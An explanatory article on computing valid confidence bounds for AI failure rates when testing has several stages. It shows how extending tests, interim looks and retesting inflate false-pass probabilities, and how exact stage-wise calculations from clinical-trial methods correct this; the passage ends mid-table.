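# Computing valid confidence when AI systems are tested in several stages

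## What a confidence figure means in a test with one stage

Developers and evaluators of AI systems often report a test result as a limit with a level of confidence, such as "the system fails in fewer than 1% of cases, with 95% confidence". To get this figure, an evaluator runs the system on a number of test cases, counts the failures, and uses the count to calculate how high the true failure rate could be. People have long used these sampling formulas for accidents and manufacturing defects, and AI evaluators now apply them to harmful answers, wrong diagnoses and faulty tool calls.

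A confidence figure can appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can also come under a third-party audit, in which an organisation independent of the developer examines the developer's claims and the evidence for them. In both settings, the reader needs to know what the figure means. The usual formulas give it a clear meaning only in a single-stage test, where the evaluator fixes the number of trials and the pass mark in advance and judges the result once.

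### Trials, failures and the limit rate

A trial is one run of the AI system on one test case, which the evaluator scores as failure or no failure. The scoring rule affects the measured failure rate, because a judge that flags borderline answers will find more failures in the same system than a lenient one. The limit rate is the failure rate that the system must be shown to stay below, which is 1% in the examples here.

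Deciding what counts as one trial takes care. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes a fixed list of prompts, where each prompt is a trial, from an adaptive attack, where an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each one on the previous answer. The whole attack is one trial, and counting its probes separately would inflate the sample a hundredfold. Kaur also points to the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged worse than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card gives only the number of failing prompts. A reader can therefore bound the share of prompts that draw such a response (0.33% to 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but cannot calculate the share of responses that fail, even though responses are what users receive.

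The formulas below also assume that trials are independent and share one failure rate. Prompts written from the same template tend to fail or succeed together, which violates independence and makes a test with no failures more likely to occur by chance.

The limit rate and the confidence level are both percentages, and people mix them up. In *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying the reliability of AI control policies, confidence concerns the uncertainty from a finite sample, while the limit is how much risk the people deploying the system will tolerate. More trials can support a higher confidence level, but they can't determine whether one failure in a hundred is acceptable.

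### The chance of passing by luck

A system that fails at exactly the limit rate should not pass the test, but it may still pass if the sample happens to contain few failures. The chance of this is the false-pass probability, and the confidence level is one minus that probability. If a test has 95% confidence, such a system passes it at most 5% of the time.

The calculation is short. Let $p$ be the failure rate and $n$ the number of trials. Because the trials are independent, any particular sequence with $i$ failures and $n-i$ successes has probability $p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$. There are $\binom{n}{i}$ such sequences, one for each way of placing the failures. If the pass mark allows at most $c$ failures, adding up the cases from none to $c$ gives the probability of a pass:

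$$P(X \le c) = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Here $X$ is the number of failures observed. Setting $p$ to the limit rate gives the false-pass probability. This is the highest chance of passing among systems that should not pass, because the sum shrinks as $p$ grows. For example, a system that fails 2% of the time has only about a 0.2% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

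When the pass mark allows no failures, only one term remains, so the false-pass probability at a 1% limit is $0.99^n$. This first drops below 5% at 299 trials, where it equals 0.0495. Kaur also gets 299 prompts. If the pass mark allows one failure, the test needs 473 trials. The chance of no failures in 473 trials is 0.0086 and the chance of exactly one is 0.0412, for a total of 0.0498. Allowing one failure in the 299-trial test would raise the false-pass probability from just under 5% to about 20%.

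Why would anyone choose the longer test? Because good systems also have bad luck.

| Failures allowed | Trials | False-pass probability at a 1% limit | Chance of a pass if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of a pass if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.0495 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.0498 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.0498 | 97% | 39% |

A system whose true error rate is a tenth of the limit still fails the 299-trial test about one time in four. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI systems that act when they seem reliable enough and otherwise defer. It defines "availability" as the chance that a system with a given true error rate is certified, and finds that this chance depends heavily on how far the error rate is below the limit. With fifty groups of cases to certify against a 10% error limit, an 80% chance of success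 for each group takes 450 examples per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

A lower limit also requires more prompts. Kaur calculates that, for the same 5% false-pass probability, a test with no failures needs 2,995 prompts at a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%.

A system therefore passes only if the test provides evidence that it is safe. A looser rule, fairly common in practice, passes a system unless the test detects a problem, which makes passing easier when the test is small or noisy. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the two rules in simulated model updates scored on 32 groups of test cases, with 512 examples in each. One group had become slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. The update passed in 99.7% of runs when it was released unless harm was detected, and in 2.6% when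 release required positive evidence that every group stayed within tolerance.

### The upper bound

Pass or fail is a crude summary, and many evaluators instead report an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the results at the stated confidence level. The standard one is the Clopper-Pearson bound (1934). Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, derives it by inverting a hypothesis test, that is, by finding the failure rates the test would not reject.

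Take the observed number of failures, $x$, and try out one candidate failure rate after another. For each candidate, compute the chance of seeing $x$ failures or fewer. If that chance is 5% or less, the candidate is too high to fit the record, so discard it. The chance falls steadily as the candidate rate rises, so there is a single crossing point $U$, where

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

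The results don't rule out any rate below $U$, which is the 95% upper bound. The solution to the equation is the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters $x+1$ and $n-x$, which a spreadsheet or statistics package can compute in one command. The software can be checked against Scholz's example of 12 events in 1,600 trials, for which the bound is 1.212%.

The bound and the pass mark lead to the same decision. Priye and colleagues state formally that the upper bound is at or below the limit exactly when the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed, calculated at the limit rate, is no more than the allowed error. No failures in 299 trials gives an upper bound of 0.997%, and one failure in 473 gives 0.999%. Both are just under the 1% limit because 299 and 473 are the smallest samples that pass with those numbers of failures. One failure in 299 trials gives 1.58%, which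 is above the limit.

For a record without failures, the equation reduces to $(1-U)^n = 0.05$, so $U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.9957, $U$ is very close to $2.9957/n$ for large $n$. Rounding up gives the "rule of three": after $n$ trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound is about $3/n$. Scholz recommends the rule for samples of 100 or more. A 1% limit requires 300 trials under the rule and 299 under the exact formula. With one failure, the 3 becomes roughly 4.74, so applying the rule of three would give a bound that is much too low.

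Scholz also discusses a shortcut, which is to assume after $n$ trials without a failure that the next one would have failed, and report a failure rate of $1/(n+1)$. For 299 trials this gives 0.33%, which as an upper bound has only about 63% confidence.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is conservative. Because failures come in whole numbers, the false-pass probability is usually somewhat below 5%, and the bound covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, often more. Some statisticians prefer shorter intervals whose coverage varies above and below 95%. Scholz keeps the conservative bound for rare events such as accidents.

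The choice can matter in AI testing, where the Wilson interval, one of these approximations, is popular. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for repeat-testing AI agents, proves its guarantee against false passes with the Clopper-Pearson interval but uses Wilson's in practice, citing similar coverage. This somewhat overstates the similarity when failure rates are very low. With no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound falls below 1% after 268 trials, but a system that fails 1% of the time has a 6.8% chance of completing 268 trials without a failure, which is more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow.

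### A property of the procedure

It is natural to read "95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%" as a 95% probability that this system is safe. The figure has a different meaning. It describes how often the test procedure would go wrong if evaluators ran it again and again on fresh samples. Zhang and colleagues make the point about their own method: the guarantee belongs to the release procedure over repeated sampling, and it is neither a probability for the particular model nor a statement about the models that get released. (A probability for the particular system is what Bayesian statistics supplies, at the price of a prior belief about the rate.)

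An extreme case shows why the distinction matters in practice. Suppose developers submit a hundred systems to the 299-trial test, and each system has a failure rate of exactly 1%. About five will pass, and all of those passes will be false, even though the test is working as advertised.

The confidence level describes a procedure, so it depends on what the evaluator would have done if the results had been different. Suppose a strict evaluator and a lenient one each run 299 trials and see no failures. The strict evaluator had planned to fail the system after a single failure. The lenient evaluator had planned to respond to a failure by running more trials and passing the system if those went well. A system at the limit rate has an extra way to pass under the lenient plan, so its false-pass probability is higher and the confidence level is lower. The calculation has to include this extra way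 to pass even though the additional trials were never needed.

The missing information is the stopping rule, which determines when testing ends and may be written or unwritten. In a single-stage test, the rule is simply to stop after trial $n$. But the evaluator must settle more than $n$ beforehand. Priye and colleagues list what must be in place before drawing the certification sample in their setting, including the scoring function, the grouping of cases and the population to be sampled. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a roughly similar approach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code has providers define their risk tiers and acceptance criteria in advance, so that they cannot shift their tolerance for risk when a deployment decision comes up.

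### How AI testing departs from a single stage

A multi-stage protocol is a test in which earlier results decide whether testing stops, continues or starts again. Statisticians have studied such tests since the Second World War, when Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis for industrial quality control. AI evaluators use several kinds of multi-stage protocol, often without calling them that. The formulas for single-stage tests are not valid for these protocols without modification.

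The simplest case is extending the test after a failure. An evaluator plans 299 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and runs another 174 trials. If there are no more failures, the record shows one failure in 473 trials, which looks the same as a pass in the longer test from the table. Extending the test is understandable, because a good system often fails the shorter one.

Evaluators may also examine results as they accumulate. Each point where they do this and could stop testing is called a look. Evaluations of language models often use fixed budgets. As an alternative, *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that monitors an evaluation inside the institute's framework and ends it once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trial settings of about 2,000 runs each, early stopping would have cut between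 57% and 97% of the runs while changing the scores very little. The package decides when to stop from the width of an interval, not from whether the system is passing, but scores near zero or the maximum tend to reach the required width sooner. To avoid missing rare successes, optstop by default treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated success rate is under 1%.

Other designs fix even less in advance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses a stopping point that depends on observed performance, and acknowledges that results may therefore vary from one run to the next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses audits in which the auditor decides during data collection what to sample and when to stop.

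Another design starts with a screen that takes little computation and follows it with a deeper test. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents one for an AI system that takes a patient's history, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The hospital first checks whether the system is reliable enough when it works through each case once. The lower confidence bound on its accuracy among the diagnoses it would accept without review must reach 95%. If it falls short, the hospital checks a version that works through each case five times and looks for agreement. If that also falls short, every case goes to a clinician. The system therefore has two chances to qualify to make some diagnoses without review. In a set of 599 patients with acute abdominal pain, the single-run version was right in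 96.67% of the cases it accepted when it accepted half of them. This was only slightly above the target, and the protocol moved up to five runs.

AI companies use screens on a larger scale, mostly to measure dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases and validates them with periodic "deeper dives". The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template by the evaluation organisation METR, lets a developer rely on low-cost benchmarks while its models remain well behind the frontier, and adds more thorough evaluations after that. If the first test wrongly clears a model, the developer may never run the more thorough one.

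Retesting after a fix raises a different problem because the system changes between stages. A developer finds a failure, retrains the model or adds a filter, and tests again. Zhang and colleagues treat a repair after a failed test as a new statistical attempt, which requires either new data or a sequential design that the evaluator declared in advance. Their procedure avoids the issue by ending the attempt when a candidate fails and keeping the existing model in service.

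Re-certifying new versions extends the sequence of tests indefinitely. OpenAI measures its tracked capabilities at each deployment its framework covers. Under the EU code, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points, complete a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and monitor it afterwards. Each new test gives a system at the limit rate another chance to pass by luck.

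## How one-stage formulas overstate assurance

Extending a test after a failure gives the system a second way to pass, but single-stage formulas count only the first, so they overstate confidence. They also overstate it when evaluators check results as they arrive, retest until the system passes, or stop once an interval seems narrow enough. Other multi-stage protocols leave the confidence level unchanged or raise it.

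### Extending a test after a failure

Take the 299-trial test that the evaluator extends by 174 trials after exactly one failure. Two or more failures in the first 299 end it with a fail. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time can pass in two ways:

- It has no failures in 299 trials. The probability is $0.99^{299} = 0.0495$.
- It has exactly one failure in 299 trials and none in the next 174. The probability is $299 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{298} \times 0.99^{174} = 0.0260$.

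The two events can't both happen, so their unrounded probabilities add up to 0.0756. The confidence level is therefore 92.4%, and false passes are about 1.5 times as common as a 95% figure implies.

The correct confidence level for a report written after either stage is 92.4%, even for a system that never needed the extension. Each stage looks fine by itself because either report would give an upper bound just under 1% "with 95% confidence".

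The extension plan passes an at-limit system whenever the full 473-trial test would, which is 4.98% of the time. Its extra false passes come from cases where the first 299 trials are clean but the next 174, which the evaluator never runs, would have contained two or more failures. These cases add 2.58 percentage points. Of the at-limit systems with a clean first stage, 52% would have failed the full test.

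A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the plan 93% of the time after an average of 338 trials, while it passes the full test 92% of the time after 473 trials. But with the current pass marks, passing the plan supports 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.13%. An evaluator can correct this by setting stricter pass marks in advance and still keep much of the saving in trials.

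One-stage formulas overstate assurance mostly for systems whose failure rate is near the limit. For a system that fails 2% of the time, the extension raises the chance of passing only from 0.24% to 0.28%.

An evaluator who extends a test once may well extend it again. The table continues the plan to further stages, using at each stage the smallest sample that would justify a pass in a single-stage test.

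| Stage | Trials so far | Failures allowed in total | False-pass probability added | Running total | Actual confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 0 | 0.0495 | 0.0495 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 473 | 1 | 0.0260 | 0.0756 | 92.4% |
| 3 | 628 | 2 | 0.0179 | 0.0935 | 90.7% |
| 4 | 773 | 3 | 0.0138 | 0.1072 | 89.3% |

To pass at the third stage, a system must have exactly two failures in 473 trials, at least one of them in the first 299, followed by 155 clean trials. The total is 0.0935 if the evaluator continues testing even when both failures occur in the first 299 trials, and 0.0852 if the evaluator stops in that case. Readers often could not tell from the written record which rule the evaluator had in mind.

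If a test can be extended indefinitely, a system exactly at the 1% failure limit eventually passes with probability one. For large samples, the pass mark is about 1.6 standard deviations below this system's expected number of failures. At 10,000 trials, the system should have about 100 failures and passes with 83. At a million trials, it should have about 10,000 and passes with roughly 9,840. If the evaluator keeps multiplying the sample by a hundred, the old trials make up only 1% of each new total. Each result then depends almost entirely on new trials, so each extension gives the system a nearly independent chance of about 5% to pass, and with unlimited extensions it eventually does. (The law of the iterated logarithm makes this argument precise.) A system with a 2% failure rate does not have this certainty, because the gap between its expected number of failures and the pass mark grows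 faster than random variation does.

### Looking while results come in

An evaluator might instead recompute the upper bound after every trial and stop as soon as it drops below 1%. By trial 773, the false-pass probability is 10.7%, the same as with four stages, because up to that point the bound can first drop below 1% only at the four sample sizes in the table.

Statisticians worked out the general effect long ago. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, asked how likely a researcher is to get a "significant" result within, say, the first 50 tests when there is nothing to find. They considered several kinds of data, including yes-or-no outcomes, for which they calculated exact answers. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints some of their figures for a test at the 5% level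 after every observation:

| Observations, with a test after each | False-positive rate, yes-or-no outcome | False-positive rate, normally distributed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The yes-or-no case amounts to testing whether a coin is fair. Its error rate starts lower because the test can't reject fairness before the sixth toss, as even five heads in a row have a two-sided probability of 6.25%. The AI test in the running example is an extreme version of this, since its first 298 looks can't produce an error.

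These figures are easy to check. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a blog post with its code, re-derives the yes-or-no column by simulating 10,000 experiments for each entry. It gets 5.7%, 10.0%, 17.3% and 22.7%, after less than an hour on a laptop. (The code runs one observation past each maximum, which makes little difference.)

Most evaluators look less often than this. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the overall chance of a false positive when two treatments are compared at equally spaced looks, with each look tested at the 5% level. It is 8% with two looks, 11% with three, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 37% with a hundred and 53% with a thousand. In practice, then, the error stays far below 100%, but it rises fastest over the first few looks, nearly tripling by the fifth.

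People sometimes misquote these numbers. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, puts the error rate for five interim analyses at close to 19%, but Pocock's table gives that figure for ten looks. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* also gives nearly 20% for ten.

Pocock describes a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned looks at the data. At the last look, tumours had responded in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. An ordinary test gives a P value just under 0.05, which would be significant if only one analysis had been planned. Pocock calculates that each of the five looks must meet a threshold of 0.0158 to keep the overall error rate at 5%, and calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

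The problem persists even though researchers know about it. In a survey Pocock reports, 33 of 40 cancer trials examined interim results, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none. Much later, *Approaches to multiplicity in publicly funded pragmatic randomised controlled trials* found that 13 of 41 trials with interim analyses made no allowance for them. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often see adding participants and retesting as a legitimate way to increase a study's power, which may be one reason the problem persists.

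Ludbrook reports an argument that a researcher whose result falls just short can use the data to re-estimate the sample size, run the extra experiments, and treat the new analysis as definitive, with no adjustment. The extension plan above is a counterexample. Both 299 and 473 are correct sample sizes for their pass marks, but the combined confidence is 92.4% because the first analysis could have ended the test with a pass.

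AI leaderboards raise the same problem with many systems at once. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate AI models answering 2,000 test items, and ran the simulation 5,000 times. At each of 200 equally spaced looks, they computed a 95% confidence set for each model's rank, using standard methods that already correct for comparing many pairs of models. A run counted as wrong if the method declared one model better than another at any look. Of the runs, 30% were wrong with an exact test for each pair, and 51% were wrong with the common z-test, which relies on a normal approximation. With only one planned look, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

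Khosravi and Huo attribute the inflation to monitoring alone. This is clearly right for the exact test. The z-test may have another source of error, because the first look comes after only ten items, when a normal approximation is rough.

Six tied models, like a system exactly at the limit rate, are close to a worst case. When the models formed two tied pairs and two clearly weaker models, the error rates fell to 9.7% and 18%. With no exact ties but some gaps of 0.4 percentage points, they were 4.6% and 11.7%. On real leaderboard data for twenty high-scoring models, the standard methods went wrong in at most 4% of item orders, excluding one test that didn't suit its data. This is only partly reassuring, because each benchmark had just 50 orders, so 4% is two orders.

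### Testing again until the system passes

Some developers respond to a failed test by making a change and running a new test from scratch. Suppose the change does nothing to the failure rate, which stays exactly at the limit, and each new test uses fresh, independent cases. The chance of at least one pass in $c$ tries is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^c$$

The system's chance of having passed is 14.3% after three tries, 40% after ten, and more than 50% after fourteen. *Self-Report Measures of Procrastination Exhibit Inconsistent Concurrent Validity*, a psychology paper, applies the formula to a study with 14 statistical tests and gets a 51% chance of at least one false discovery.

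Three stages of extension gave 9.3%, lower than the 14.3% for three fresh tests, because an extension still counts earlier failures that a fresh test would discard. A system that starts badly therefore has to make up for it in later stages. For the same reason, the formula overstates the error from repeated looks at accumulating data. It gives 40% for ten looks, about twice Pocock's figure.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests several candidate versions and releases whichever one passes. If twenty independent candidates are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A reader who sees only the successful report cannot tell whether it describes a first attempt.

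If the change fixes something, the old failures are little evidence about the new version, and it would be unfair to count them against it. But the developer usually can't tell beforehand whether a fix has worked, and a pass on the third attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. If the developer reuses the old test cases, the attempts are no longer independent and the formula doesn't apply.

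### Stopping once the interval looks narrow

Stopping when an estimate is precise enough can be less safe than it seems, because near zero a favourable result also looks precise. The evaluator may therefore stop on a favourable result without waiting for one.

Evaluators often measure precision with the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed failure rate and $n$ is the number of trials. Suppose an evaluator first checks the standard error after 100 trials and stops testing once it is below half a percentage point. If there have been no failures, the standard error is zero, so testing ends with a reported failure rate of 0% and no apparent uncertainty. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 36.6% chance of producing this result. The normal approximation is poor at low failure rates even without early stopping, but it does less harm when the number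 of trials is fixed. At a 1% failure rate, the evaluator would need about 396 trials to reach the same precision target. If the test is fixed at that length, a nominal 95% upper bound falls below the true rate in 9.3% of tests.

An exact interval removes most, but not all, of this error. Suppose the evaluator computes the Clopper-Pearson upper bound after every trial and stops when it is less than one percentage point above the observed failure rate. Testing then ends at trial 299 with no failures, at 373 with one and at 427 with two. If the true failure rate is 1.47%, the bound is too low in all three cases. Together they occur in 5.6% of tests, more than the 5% the bound is supposed to allow.

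The mistake has also appeared in the statistical literature. Chen and Chen (2013), in *Exact Group Sequential Methods for Estimating a Binomial Proportion*, describe a "fundamental flaw" in an earlier method, which was based on the assumption that an ordinary interval keeps its confidence level even if sampling stops once the interval is narrow enough. An exact method requires proof that the whole procedure, including its stopping rule, reaches the stated confidence for every possible failure rate. Chen and Chen add that checking a list of candidate rates isn't a proof, because the coverage jumps between them.

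The optstop software uses wider intervals near zero, which reduce the risk of stopping on an early run of zeros but don't by themselves give an ordinary interval a known confidence level.

### When stages do no harm

Some early stops need no correction. In the 299-trial test with no failures allowed, the evaluator can stop at the first failure because the system has already failed the test. Stopping then doesn't change which sequences of results lead to a pass, so the false-pass probability is still 0.0495.

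LTCC, a teaching network for doctoral students in mathematics, gives the general argument in its lecture notes. One test runs all $m$ trials and rejects a hypothesis if there are at least $r$ events. Another stops and rejects as soon as the $r$-th event occurs. The second test rejects exactly when the first would have, so the two have the same error probabilities. In the 473-trial test with one failure allowed, the evaluator can therefore stop at the second failure.

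Stopping the 299-trial test at the first failure shortens it considerably. The test takes an average of 95 trials for a system whose failure rate is at the limit, and about 10 for a system that fails 10% of the time. A pass still requires all 299 trials, because a system with no failures in the first 200 could fail a later one.

Requiring a system to pass every stage lowers the false-pass probability. Here is what happens to an at-limit system if the evaluator combines the two tests from the running example in different ways:

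| Rule | False-pass probability at a 1% limit | Chance of a pass if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in the first 299 trials | 0.0495 | 74% |
| At most one failure in 473 trials | 0.0498 | 92% |
| Pass either test | 0.0756 | 93% |
| Pass both tests | 0.0238 | 73% |

The extension plan uses the "either" rule. A developer who describes it as "two stages of testing, each at 95% confidence" makes it sound more like the "both" rule, whose false-pass probability is less than a third as high.

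The last column shows that requiring a pass at both stages also makes good systems fail more often. An evaluator can partly offset this by making each stage less strict. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, use this idea in A/B tests, which compare two versions of something such as a web page. If the result has to be significant at several interim analyses, each analysis can use a less strict threshold. With two independent stages, a false-pass probability of 22% at each gives about 5% overall. In the running example, this means requiring two clean batches of 150 trials, which is the same as requiring 300 clean trials in a single test.

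When a screen comes before a deeper test, it adds a way to pass only if it can clear a system by itself rather than just reject it. The hospital protocol lets the screen clear the clinical AI system, so it belongs with the "either" rule.

### The observed failure rate

A protocol can have a correct false-pass probability and still give a misleading estimate of the failure rate. For example, a protocol might stop at the first failure, or after 299 trials without one. A failure on trial 10 gives an observed rate of 10%, and one on trial 50 gives 2%. If the system's true rate is 1%, the observed rate averages 4.6% over many tests, including those with no failures. The average is too high because a failure ends testing immediately.

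Stopping after good results pushes the estimate the other way. A system with a lucky start keeps its flattering record, while one with an unlucky start goes on to more trials, which tend to bring its record back towards the truth. For an evaluator who stops after 299 clean trials and otherwise always continues to 473, the average observed rate for a 1% system is 0.98%, so the bias is slight. It looks much worse to a reader who sees only the passes. At-limit systems that pass the extension plan have an average observed rate of 0.07%. (A single-stage test also selects for luck in this way, which is one reason to report the upper bound rather than the observed rate.)

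Early results are especially unreliable. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* warns that test statistics are unstable at that point. In Pocock's lymphoma trial, for example, the gap between the two response rates was 24 percentage points at the first look, 2 at the third and 18 at the last. Investigators who stopped at the first look would have reported the largest of these three gaps.

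For a series of tests, one can avoid the bias by dividing total failures by total trials instead of averaging the rates from individual tests. By Wald's identity, the expected number of failures equals the failure rate times the expected number of trials, as long as the decision to stop depends only on results already seen. If testing stops at the first failure, a test of a system with a 1% failure rate averages 0.95 failures and 95 trials, which gives the correct 1%. The totals must include the tests that the system failed.

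## The case for fixing the stages in advance and calculating exactly

The extension plan in the running example has 92.4% confidence instead of 95% because a system at the limit rate has two routes to a pass and the usual formula counts only one. The direct remedy is to count both. Before the first trial, the evaluator writes down whether each possible result ends testing in a pass, ends it in a fail, or extends it, and for how long. Anyone can then calculate the probability that a system at the limit rate passes by each route, and the sum is the false-pass probability of the whole protocol.

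The calculation needs no prior belief about the system and no large-sample approximation. The evaluator can do it before running any trials, and can tighten the pass marks if the total is too high. Writing the plan also settles questions that a record of results leaves open, such as what the evaluator would have done after two early failures.

### From factory inspection to clinical trials

In the 1920s and 1930s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out "double sampling" for batches of manufactured parts. An inspector draws a sample and accepts the batch if the sample has few defects or rejects it if the sample has many. If the count falls in between, the inspector draws another sample and decides based on the defects from both. Very good and very bad batches rarely need the second sample, so inspectors examine fewer parts on average.

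The extension plan has the same structure, except that it joins two tests that an evaluator sized separately, while Dodge and Romig set the sample sizes and acceptance numbers of both samples together.

Military purchasers later used plans with more stages, called multiple sampling plans. A 1963 standard, MIL-STD-105D, included them, and the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) replaced that standard. Wald's wartime sequential test went further and allowed a decision after every item. In early cancer trials, doctors similarly treat a small group of patients, stop if too few tumours respond, and otherwise recruit more.

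Medical regulators now expect statisticians to account for a trial's stages when they report results. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews confidence interval methods for trials that change course according to planned rules. It reports that the US Food and Drug Administration asks for caution with ordinary confidence intervals after such trials, while European guidance requires methods with a confidence level fixed beforehand.

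### Adding up every route to a pass

A test of 473 trials has $2^{473}$ possible sequences of results, too many to list. *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) points out that even 30 patients give more than a billion sequences, but that the calculation needs only the probability of reaching each point where the clinical trial stops. It can combine sequences with the same number of trials and failures into one entry, called a state.

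Let $f_n(x)$ be the probability that there have been $x$ failures after $n$ trials and that testing is still going on. At the start, $f_0(0)=1$. One more trial either succeeds and leaves the number of failures unchanged, or fails and raises it by one:

$$f_{n+1}(x) = (1-p)\,f_n(x) + p\,f_n(x-1)$$

Whenever the plan ends testing in a state, the evaluator adds that state's probability to a running total for "pass" or "fail" and sets its entry to zero. Once every entry is zero, the pass total calculated at the limit rate is the false-pass probability.

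In the extension plan, a system at the limit has a 0.1496 probability of exactly one failure in the first 299 trials, and only that state continues. The probability of no failures is added to the pass total, and the probability of two or more, 0.8009, is added to the fail total. Another 174 trials bring the pass total to 0.0756, as calculated earlier. The whole calculation uses fewer than a thousand states.

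An evaluator could skip the recursion and add 5% for each stage, which gives a ceiling of 10%. That ceiling is valid but higher than necessary, because many at-limit systems that would pass the longer test have already passed the shorter one. Simulation is another option, but with 10,000 runs, an estimate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, which is too large to tell a plan at 4.99% from one at 5.02%.

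The false-pass probability at the limit rate is an upper bound for worse systems only if worse systems pass less often, so the evaluator needs to check that they do. This condition holds whenever changing a success to a failure can never change the overall result from fail to pass, as in the extension plan. A protocol that sends a system to an easier test after an early failure could violate it, and the evaluator would then have to calculate the false-pass probability at higher failure rates too.

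Free software for this is easy to find. R Documentation's *gsBinomialExact* describes a function that computes the chance of crossing each boundary and the expected sample size. Another package comes with a small example that makes a good check, a medical trial from Lloyd's *Exact Confidence Limits after a Sequential Trial* with groups of 5, 6, 5 and 9 patients. The treatment succeeds if total responses reach 5, 9, 11 or 13 after the respective groups, and the trial stops for failure if the total is at most 2, 4, 5 or 12. For a treatment that works in 40% of patients, the package gives a 9.59% chance of success. Working through the recursion by hand gives the same figure and takes about a page.

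The method also works for more complicated designs. *A Globally Calibrated Bayesian Optimal Phase II Design for Adaptive Enrichment Trials* (2026) applies it to cancer trials that start with all patients and may narrow to those with a particular biomarker. The states include how many patients have the biomarker and how many in each group have responded. The calculation is still exact, and it gives both the thresholds and the performance of the finished design.

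### An upper bound after several stages

A reader may want an upper bound on the failure rate as well as a pass or fail. In a single-stage test, the number of failures alone ranks the possible results from best to worst. In a test with several stages, a result has two parts, the stage at which testing stopped and the number of failures, and it isn't obvious how to rank, for example, two failures in 299 trials against four in 473.

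Lloyd (2021), in *Exact confidence limits after a group sequential single arm binary trial*, credits the first published method for exact limits in this setting to Jennison and Turnbull (1983), whose *Confidence intervals for a binomial parameter following a multistage test* supplied tables for the MIL-STD-105D plans and some three-stage medical designs. The method extends the Clopper-Pearson bound. The evaluator ranks every possible result of the protocol from best to worst, and the upper bound is the failure rate at which the observed result and all better ones have a combined probability of 5%.

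In the extension plan, the best result is a clean first stage and the next best is one failure in 473 trials. The bound for one failure in 473 therefore solves

$$(1-U)^{299} + 299\,U(1-U)^{472} = 0.05$$

which gives $U = 1.13\%$. The single-stage formula gave 0.999% for the same record.

A clean first stage keeps its bound of 0.997%, because no result ranks above it. This is consistent with the 92.4% figure, which applies to an evaluator who claims "below 1%" after either route. The new bounds support that claim only after a clean first stage, which a system at the limit has 4.95% of the time. An evaluator who wants one bound that holds for every pass has to use 1.13%.

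Evaluators can choose how to rank the remaining results. *Accounting for Inconsistent Use of Covariate Adjustment in Group Sequential Trials* (2022) lists four orderings in common use. The stage-wise ordering ranks results first by when testing stopped. For trials that can stop early only for success, *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) defines it so that an earlier stop outranks a later one, and results from the same stage are ranked by their test statistics. If a protocol can also stop early for failure, early failures rank at the bottom. The sample-mean ordering ranks results by observed rate, regardless of stage. The other two use likelihood-ratio and score statistics, which also depend on the amount of data behind each rate.

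For the extension plan, two of these orderings give the following 95% upper bounds:

| Result | Single-stage formula | Stage-wise ordering | Observed-rate ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 299 (pass) | 0.997% | 0.997% | 0.997% |
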